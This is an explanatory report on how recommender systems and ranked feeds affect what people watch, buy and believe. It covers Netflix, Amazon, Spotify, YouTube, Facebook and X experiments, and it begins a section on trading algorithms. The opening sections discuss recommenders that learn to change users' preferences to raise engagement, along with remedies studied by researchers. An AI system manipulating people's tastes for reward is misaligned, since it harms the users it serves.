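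Even a lasting change in what people watch may not mean that their tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines this problem with a field experiment that temporarily showed users more of one kind of content. Suppose a recommender underestimates how much someone likes that content. It rarely shows it to them, so it collects little data that could correct the estimate. The intervention provides that data, and the recommender keeps showing more of the content after the intervention ends. The user's feed has changed permanently, but the user may have liked the content all along. If this explanation is right, the lasting effect should be largest for users whose tastes the recommender had the least data on.

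This supports Freitas-Groff's objection that a system may do better by introducing people to things they already wanted, and it suggests how a platform could separate the two explanations. The platform could give one group of users a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one for several months, then show both groups the same random selection of items. The recommender's knowledge of each user would no longer affect what they saw, so any remaining difference in what the groups chose would suggest that the people had changed. No published test of these systems has made this comparison. The incentive exists in live systems and simulated learners act on it, but these studies don't establish that a live system has changed people's preferences because doing so increased its reward.

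### Remedies and the problem of the baseline

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive or limit its effects. One is the path-specific objective of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, which Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss. It rewards a system only for effects that come about in acceptable ways. A feed would get credit for finding a post the user likes, but not for clicks gained by changing what the user likes. In the outrage example, it would score every showing of outrage at its original 0.25. Twenty rounds of outrage would then total 5.0 clicks, less than the 6.0 for varied content.

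It is hard to know what a user would have wanted without the feed's influence. Everitt and colleagues had earlier suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. Kenton and colleagues showed that this may not help. If engineers train the user model on past clicks, as they commonly do, the model learns how people respond to being influenced, and the recommender again has an incentive to influence them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if engineers never update the model, someone who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed will keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

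Carroll and colleagues propose comparing the changes a recommender causes with "safe shifts", a short list of changes that its designers trust. A recommender that stays close to the list is probably acceptable, and one that departs from it needs investigation. They also build this into training by maximising

engagement + *v* × engagement judged by "safe" preferences

where *v* sets how much the second term counts. They use two sets of safe preferences, the user's initial ones and those the user would have developed with a random recommender, and add a term for each.

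If the initial preferences are the only standard, outrage in the worked example scores 9.78 + 5.0*v* and varied content scores 6.0 + 6.0*v*. Varied content scores higher only if *v* is greater than 3.78, so the designer would have to give the user's original tastes almost four times the weight of actual clicks.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the penalty kept users much closer to their original tastes. The long-horizon recommender's score by those tastes rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while its engagement fell about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but platforms launch new systems for gains of less than 1%. A company is unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily, though the loss on a real platform could be very different.

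*Constructive Alignment* (2026) starts from meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should develop, such as wanting limits on a system's influence. It proposes capping how far a system may move someone's preferences, compared with a baseline system, both in a single step and in total. In the outrage example, each showing moves the click probability by 0.03, so a cap of 0.05 per step would never apply, but a total cap of 0.10 would stop the feed after three showings.

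All of these proposals need a baseline, and each candidate has problems. If the baseline is what someone liked at the start, a feed that introduces a listener to jazz looks as suspect as one that makes a voter angrier. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude and say they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. Their other baseline, a random recommender, allows tastes to develop. But few people would choose a random feed, and it isn't neutral, because in their simulation it also shifted users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the myopic and long-horizon recommenders.

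## How much recommendations change what people watch and buy

A recommender's effect on what people choose is easier to measure than its effect on what they prefer. But companies usually publish the share of viewing or sales that passes through recommendations, which can be far larger than the share that recommendations cause.

### Netflix's 80%

The most quoted figure of this kind comes from *The Netflix Recommender System*, where Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote that the system "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that the other 20% came from search. So viewing seems to have counted as recommended unless it began in the search bar. Their recommender includes the "Continue Watching" row, which lists programmes the viewer has already started. Someone who opens the sixth episode of a series from that row apparently adds to the 80%, but would almost certainly have found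 the episode anyway.

Suppose 80 of every 100 hours watched on Netflix start from a recommended row. If Netflix removed those rows, viewers might still watch for 70 of those 80 hours, using search to find programmes, and give up on the other 10. Recommendations would then cause only 10% of viewing, even though 80% starts from them. They might also change which programmes people watch in the other 70 hours, which neither percentage measures.

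Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) still use the figure in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. They write that the recommender "drives" about 80% of the 97 billion hours people streamed in the first half of 2026, apparently taking the percentage from the 2015 article. That percentage only measures where people clicked, so "drives" is too strong.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

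Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat. But people who need gloves often need hats, and this shopper might have searched for one anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, call such a click a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which would not have happened without the recommendation.

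To separate the two, they used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 for 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar. About 30% of the visits to Amazon product pages came from recommendations. The researchers looked for days when visits to one product suddenly rose at least fivefold while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed fairly steady. They required steady direct visits because the same event can raise interest in both products. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, for example, some viewers probably became interested in all of his books, so extra clicks from one to another would be weak evidence that the recommendations had caused the visits.

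If interest in the recommended product is steady, any extra clicks on it must come from the extra visitors who see the recommendation. Suppose a product normally gets 100 visits a day, which lead to 12 clicks on the recommendation. One day it gets 600 visits and 27 clicks. The 500 extra visits produced 15 extra clicks, a causal rate of 3%. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would cause only 3 of the usual 12 clicks, and the other 9 would be convenience clicks.

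These proportions match the study's result. Across more than 4,000 such surges, the causal rate was about 3%, and at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations. The estimate covers only page views, not purchases, and only one list, "Customers who bought this also bought". Popular products and ebooks are over-represented in the sample, and the people who arrive in a surge may differ from a product's usual visitors.

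Sharma and colleagues also describe two older trials with results in the same direction. In 2012, a Latin American shopping site randomly showed or hid recommendations for 600,000 users over a month, and recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. Before that, a mobile games shop estimated that personalised recommendations could have raised sales by up to 3.6%, but it compared them with an earlier period without recommendations. The shopping trial fits the Amazon estimate quite well. If 30% of page views come through recommendations and a quarter of those would not have happened otherwise, recommendations add 7.5 views to the 92.5 that would have happened anyway, an increase of about 8%.

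Recommenders have improved greatly since then, so these numbers are not a guide to today's shops. It isn't clear whether the causal share has risen or fallen. A better system finds more things that people would never have found themselves, which would raise the share, but it also better predicts what they were about to look for, which would lower it.

A convenience click may still help the shopper by saving a search. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, list easier navigation as a possible benefit, along with showing people products they value more and giving them more product information. They ran a randomised field experiment to find out which matters most.

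### Replacing the recommender with a worse one

Netflix researchers have since estimated what would happen if the company used a cruder system. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model of the choices of about two million American users, who had some 7,000 titles available, over 35 days in early 2025. The model gives each title a score for each user:

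appeal = fit with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + chance

The researchers' model infers a person's tastes from what they have already watched. How much a recommendation adds to the chance that they watch a title is harder to estimate, because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to want them anyway. The researchers used the fact that Netflix varies its recommendations somewhat at random to learn from the results, so similar users see different titles. They then checked the model against an experiment in which eight groups of about a million users each saw more of one kind of programme for five weeks. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

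The table shows the model's estimates for three replacements. Concentration is the sum of each title's squared share of viewing. It is 0.5 if two titles each have half the viewing, and 0.82 if one has 90% and the other 10%.

| Replacement recommender | Chance that a user watches anything on a given day | Concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's approach about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |
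| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Titles picked at random | −16% | −2.5% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the claim that recommendations cause 80% of viewing. The model predicts that if Netflix filled its recommended rows at random, people would still watch on 84% as many days as they do now, because they could search, continue a series or happen to like something on the page. This figure counts days with any viewing, not hours watched, and Zielnicki and colleagues think they probably underestimate the effect of recommendations, because users would learn to distrust bad ones. Five of the six researchers also have a financial stake in Netflix, although a small estimate doesn't make the company look better.

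People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than an average person who doesn't get the recommendation. The researchers attribute 51.3% of this gap to selection, meaning that the recommender picked people who were already more likely to watch. They attribute another 6.8% to the effect the recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% to the additional effect it has on the people it targets.

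A made-up example shows how these parts add up. Out of 10,000 average users, 10 would watch a documentary unprompted and 20 would watch it if Netflix recommended it. Out of 10,000 users whom Netflix targets, 80 would watch it unprompted and 160 would watch it with the recommendation. The targeted group with the recommendation therefore has 150 more viewers than the average group without it. Selection accounts for 70 of them, the basic effect of a recommendation for 10, and targeting for the remaining 70.

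The recommendation doubles the audience in both groups, which adds 80 viewers in one and 10 in the other. The Netflix model similarly gives a title the same bonus for every user, so a recommendation adds the most viewers among people who already lean toward the title. The large share attributed to targeting therefore depends partly on that assumption. It also fits an unalarming picture in which the recommender mostly finds people with a latent interest and gives them a push.

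### Two algorithms, or one and none

Aridor and colleagues report an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix released. The updated recommender increased viewing by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds per hour watched, and increased the number of different titles people played by 1.2%.

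Both groups had a mature recommender, so the 0.37% increase in viewing measures the effect of two months of improvements to it, not the effect of recommendations as a whole. The same limitation applies to most results that platforms publish, including Kuaishou's for OneRec.

It is hard to define what a service without a recommender would look like. A service with 7,000 titles would still have to show them in some order, such as by date, alphabetically or by popularity, or show only a search box. Each alternative would give a different estimate of the recommender's effect. People would also adapt over time by asking friends, reading reviews or cancelling their subscriptions. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss much of this, and it couldn't show how film-makers would respond if every service removed its recommender at once.

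### Small totals and large winners

A recommender may barely affect how much people watch and still have a large effect on which titles succeed. Suppose a million people would watch something on a streaming service one evening, including 5,000 who would watch a lesser-known film. A new ranking leads 20,000 other viewers to switch from a hit to that film, and 2,000 more people to watch it instead of going to bed. Total viewing rises by only 0.2%, but the film's audience grows more than fivefold, to 27,000.

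The effects were milder in the Netflix experiment, where viewing rose by 0.37%, the concentration of plays fell by 1.2%, and the concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7%. The most popular 5% of titles lost some share, mainly to moderately popular ones, and the least popular half gained very little. Aridor and colleagues think this is because Netflix already matches hits to viewers well and has too little data on obscure titles. None of the updates was designed to promote moderately popular titles.

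People's choices can shift much more when they see what others chose. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero, so the researchers could compare how the same songs fared in eight separate runs.

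In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. The songs that became hits also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

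*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity ranking of songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

The music site sorted songs by a popularity count and had no learning algorithm. Such a system would not qualify as AI under the EU's definition, yet it could make a song succeed or fail. Commercial recommenders use popularity as one input among many, and their users also hear about songs from friends and the radio. The experiments are therefore better evidence that ordering can decide which songs succeed than of how often this happens on Netflix or Spotify.

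An average can also hide gains for some people and losses for others. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026), in *Beyond the Stars*, ran an online experiment in which participants earned money by choosing products and could see ratings from earlier buyers. Ratings raised earnings when everyone valued the products alike. When different types of consumer valued different products, ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money toward whichever type the early ratings happened to favour.

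### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". One group got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. The other got suggestions from a neural network that used their music listening and demographic details.

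Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, compared with Netflix's 0.37%, but it added only about 2 streams per 100 people to a base of about 8. Nearly all of the increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. A large percentage increase is easier to get in something people rarely do than in something they already do every evening.

Among people who played any podcasts, each person's listening was 11.5% less varied by category in the personalised group, while differences between people were about 6% greater. The drop in variety could partly be due to more newcomers listening in that group, but Holtz and colleagues also found a decline when they estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system.

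Other recommenders have had the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left each person's choices as varied as before, or more so, but made the group's choices less varied. This can happen if four people who each chose a different item all end up choosing the same two, so that each person's choices grow from one item to two while the group's shrink from four to two. Whether recommenders narrow people's choices therefore depends on the algorithm and on whether one looks at individuals or the whole group.

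Listeners in the personalised group also played about 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered, such as search. But once the two-week trial ended and both groups saw the same podcast suggestions, the differences between them shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared.

### Ratings as anchors

Some recommenders also predict how much people will like an item. If someone is unsure what a song is worth, a predicted rating may act as an anchor, pulling their own judgement toward it. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*. Participants saw a star rating for each song and said how much they would pay for it. They believed the ratings came from a system that had learned their tastes, but the researchers had assigned them at random. According to the Carlson School of Management, each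 extra star raised the amount people would pay by 10–15%.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, an earlier study by the same team, looked at television programmes. Participants rated the programmes straight after watching, and the system's rating still shifted theirs toward it.

Because the song ratings were random, people's existing tastes can't explain the result, so it is clearer evidence of influence than most platform data. But the effect was small and the setting artificial. The three song experiments had 169 participants in total, all college students, according to an article by the researchers that Low (2018) reposted. Most feeds no longer show a predicted rating. In those that do, the system may learn from ratings it has inflated, reinforcing its errors.

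### Bots that stand in for YouTube viewers

Knowing what people would have watched without recommendations is especially important for YouTube, because both sides of the dispute have real data. Researchers who sent bots to click on recommendations found politically slanted videos, but they didn't know whether real viewers would have chosen anything milder. Other researchers tracked what real people watched but didn't see what YouTube had recommended to them.

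Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with the viewing histories of 125 real users, 93 of them heavy viewers of far-right videos and 32 who mostly watched centrist ones. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them as having the same tastes. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. Of the other three, one played the top recommendation in the sidebar, one played a random recommendation from the sidebar, and one played a random recommendation from the homepage.

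On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It also appeared after someone had watched several far-right videos in quick succession, when a recommender might be expected to suggest too many similar videos. An experiment with viewers of far-left videos gave similar results.

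The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a person's viewing changes. Bots with a far-right history switched to videos that a centrist viewer had watched. Within about 30 videos, the sidebar looked much like the sidebar of someone who had watched centrist videos all along. The homepage changed more slowly, particularly after a long far-right history, and was still showing a few far-right videos 90 videos later.

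These results fit the evidence from Munger and Phillips that demand for extreme videos doesn't mainly come from the algorithm. They are evidence against the claim that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step to extreme videos, at least since it changed its recommender in 2019. Nobody can rerun the earlier version to test it. The viewing histories came only from desktop computers, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers scored whole channels rather than individual videos. The results don't show whether such videos change anyone's political opinions.

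Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between a viewer's path and a bot's path the viewer's "preference", but YouTube had probably suggested some of the videos in the real viewers' histories. Their bots show where YouTube's suggestions lead someone who stops choosing, but not what that person would have watched if YouTube had never suggested anything.

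## How much ranked feeds change political opinions

Researchers can use bots to follow YouTube's recommendations, but to find out whether ranked feeds change political opinions, they have to alter real users' feeds and then survey them. The two most prominent such experiments seem to contradict each other. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram users who went without the ranking algorithm for three months kept much the same political attitudes. In 2023, users who switched to X's ranking algorithm became more conservative on several issues.

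The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the effect on X appeared only among people who had not been using the algorithm before, and the 2020 experiment tested the opposite change, from a ranked feed to a chronological one.

### Taking the algorithm away

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the 2020 experiment with academics. Andrew Guess and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2023. For three months around the US presidential election, some consenting users got a chronological feed and others kept the ranked one.

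People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet the surveys found no detectable difference in their views on issues, feelings about the two parties or political knowledge.

Two related experiments from the same project, one that reduced reshared posts and one that reduced posts from like-minded sources, also did not change political attitudes. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, covers both experiments.

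Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after election day to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes. People who kept the ranked feed were temporarily seeing less misinformation than usual, so readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm shows people less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

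The criticism mainly concerns misinformation, but it also somewhat weakens the result on attitudes. If Facebook's usual algorithm does change opinions, comparing a chronological feed with a milder version of that algorithm could understate the effect. Finding out by how much would require repeating the experiment in an ordinary period.

### Switching the algorithm on

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues run an experiment without X's cooperation, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned active US users to one of the two tabs and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey had 4,965 participants.

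Before the experiment, 76% of these people used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Some people in each group had to switch feeds and the rest kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The index combines questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 moves someone from the middle of a line of 100 people to about 55th place. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be close to zero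 or nearly twice the estimate.

Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 3,760 people started on the ranked feed and about 1,200 on the chronological one, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference.

The table gives the results for each of the four groups on three of the questions.

| Feed before | Feed during the experiment | Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follow any conservative account |
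|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked | Ranked | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Ranked | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along, while those who stayed off it throughout answered differently. A lasting effect would produce this pattern, but only the comparisons between people who started on the same feed are randomised.

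The experiment did not detectably change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel toward their own party than toward the other one.

These results don't fit Russell's argument very well. He expected feeds to push people toward the extremes, where their clicks are easier to predict, but here the average opinion moved in one direction and the two parties' feelings about each other stayed the same. However, the shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. That could widen the gap between the parties on these issues without showing up in the polarisation measure. The sample was too small to test these group differences reliably.

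It isn't clear why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, in this case Elon Musk. But they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. If conservative posts draw more reactions, a system that maximises engagement would promote them regardless of the owner's views.

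### Accounts people keep following

To see what the algorithm changed, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts on each tab for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up about a third of both. The feeds differed more in who was posting. Political activists accounted for 27.3% of posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations accounted for 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

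Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people follow accounts that the algorithm introduces to them. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then follows five activists recommended by the ranked feed who each post ten times a day. If this person goes back to the chronological feed, the activists will still supply 50 of the 150 daily posts, or a third of the feed.

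In the experiment, people who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological tabs was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

This could also explain the 2020 result. Participants in that experiment had already been using Facebook's or Instagram's ranked feed, so moving them to a chronological one resembles switching the algorithm off on X. They kept the friends and pages they had found before the switch. The experiment therefore shows that removing the algorithm for three months has little effect on people's attitudes, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of earlier use.

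Experiments in which people quit a platform give this explanation some support, since quitting cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, around the 2020 election, quitting reduced participants' self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who quit Facebook also lose their friends' posts and gain free time, so these experiments can't show that the followed accounts are responsible.

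The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Only 556 people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed, and the difference between 8.0% and 11.7% in the table comes to about ten people. That 3.7-point difference is also smaller than the 5.5-point difference in views on the Trump investigations, so first-time followers of conservative accounts probably don't explain the whole shift. People who already followed some conservative accounts may have added more, and seven weeks of reading the ranked feed could have had a direct effect.

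The asymmetry could also come from differences between the users of the two feeds. People have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results. But Gauthier and colleagues accept that the two groups may also differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, and so might react differently to the same posts.

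The researchers relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Among the smaller number who ran the browser extension, 89% were on the assigned setting. People who ignored the instructions would tend to make the measured effect too small. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covers one platform in one summer. X attracts people who want to read about politics, and it has since replaced the ranking model that these participants used.

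### Changing one thing about a feed

A ranked feed and a chronological one differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which posts affect people. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. Their browser extension used a language model to find these posts on X and moved them up or down the feed. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 campaign, in the weeks after Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the race.

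Researchers often measure partisan feelings with a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60 degrees. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, seeing fewer hostile posts for ten days improved feelings by 2.1 degrees. Beckwith, in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the results as direct causal evidence that the ranking of posts matters. Makin reports that the extension used in the experiment worked only in web browsers, so it could not change what people saw in phone apps.

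This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues finding no change in affective polarisation. Chronological feeds contain hostile posts too, and switching between the two tabs also changes how much news and entertainment users see. An experiment that changes only the hostile posts can detect an effect that a comparison of whole feeds might miss.

A larger experiment found a similar but smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added posts from a politically varied set of credible news sources. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find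 valuable.

Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Stray and colleagues point out that the average American gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. They found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

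The polarisation result is barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten outcomes the researchers planned to examine. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five rankings pointed in the same direction and the size is close to the effect in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Both effects are small compared with the average of 5.4 degrees that Stray and colleagues cite from a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation. Many of those attempts were one-off exercises whose effects may fade, whereas a platform can run a different ranking indefinitely.

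Ranked feeds can also change how people see others' politics. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders create feeds, and assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that the feed built to maximise engagement showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

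Video recommendations have so far shown less effect on opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave some people politically one-sided recommendations and others a balanced mix, then asked for their views on policy. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on those views.

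This is good evidence that an evening of one-sided suggestions doesn't convert people, but it can't rule out the slower process that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in which someone subscribes to a new channel and watches it for months. Stray and colleagues also warn that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to real ones.

### Posts written for the ranking

All these experiments change what some users see and compare them with other users on the same platform. Both groups read posts by people who know that the platform ranks posts and who want to reach a large audience. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that these comparisons miss a second effect. Ranking gives some messages more reach, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the posts available to everyone gradually change. He calls engagement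 ranking a "selection environment", by analogy with natural selection.

Suppose that on a platform without ranking, 20 of every 100 posts would be hostile. Ranking gives hostile posts more reach, so people write more of them, and the number rises to 30. The ranked feed also promotes these posts, so 36 of every 100 posts its users see are hostile. An experiment that moves some users to a chronological feed would show a difference of only 6, because those users would still see 30. The total effect of ranking is 16, the difference between 36 and the 20 that users would see if the platform had never used ranking.

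Selection could make the average post more hostile even if no individual changed how they write. Hostile accounts might gain followers while milder ones lose readers and stop posting.

Comparisons between heavy and light users have the same limitation. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed two large panels of Americans, tracked their online activity, and found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and becoming worse at telling true claims from false ones. But if false claims that spread widely on social media also reach television and conversation, they will affect people who rarely use these sites, and comparing heavy and light users won't measure that effect.

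Munger makes a similar case about YouTube's video creators. In response to the 2020 Meta experiments, he argued that this feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

There is good evidence that the incentive exists. Petrova (2026), in *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds*, reports on an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. But that could partly reflect what audiences like, and attacks would probably draw more replies on a chronological feed too. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a theoretical model of what ranking could add. In the model, reactions make a post more visible, which brings more reactions, and giving more weight to likes or reshares amplifies misinformation.

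*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) suggests why provoking opponents is effective. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and scored the posts in their feeds for the same values. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted when ranking those posts. The second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

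Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but this was less true of the posts they replied to, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and X's August 2026 code gives it 10 times the weight. The algorithm may therefore show more posts of the same kind to someone who replies in anger, and the original post's author gets a larger audience.

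Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, presents this loop as an established fact in the opening line, but the study was observational, and Epstein and colleagues say that future work must test the proposed mechanism causally. The data on participants' own behaviour are also thin. They cover 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. The study did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed or whether people who post on X adapted to the reward.

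The most direct evidence that posters adapt comes from Facebook's 2018 change to its ranking, which rewarded comments and reshares. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published extracts from an internal Facebook report in which a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The team had a reason to blame Facebook, but its job was to notice what spreads, and it described the kind of response that Clementson has in mind.

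Participants in the Bluesky experiment did not change how they posted, but the experiment did not test the effect of rewarding posts with extra reach. It changed only what participants read, not how many people saw their posts, so someone in the engagement group got no extra reach for posting an insult. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopted them, because journalists and politicians would adjust what they post, but their design can't measure this either.

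Testing the argument would require separate populations with their own posters and audiences, like the eight "worlds" in the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues. A platform could change its ranking in some countries but not others and track what politicians post before and after. Because countries differ in their elections, news media and parties, a convincing test would need many of them. The change would also have to last long enough for people to learn which posts the new ranking shows to more users.

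## How trading models and trading apps affect investors' choices

Financial software can influence investors in two ways. Trading models change share prices and liquidity (how much people can buy or sell without moving the price), and people respond to those changes. Brokers' apps and robo-advisers, which suggest or manage portfolios automatically, deal with customers directly, much as a feed does. The best-known failure involving trading models is the flash crash of 2010, and the program at its centre did not learn from data.

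### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had already made traders in US markets nervous. By mid-afternoon, sellers were having trouble finding buyers, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the US futures regulator, the CFTC.

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises what regulators found. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion, and the firm sold them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

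The rule's weakness is that volume can rise even when no more people want to buy. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 2,700 in the next. If volume doubled because traders were rapidly passing contracts to one another, the program would sell 5,400, however far the price had fallen.

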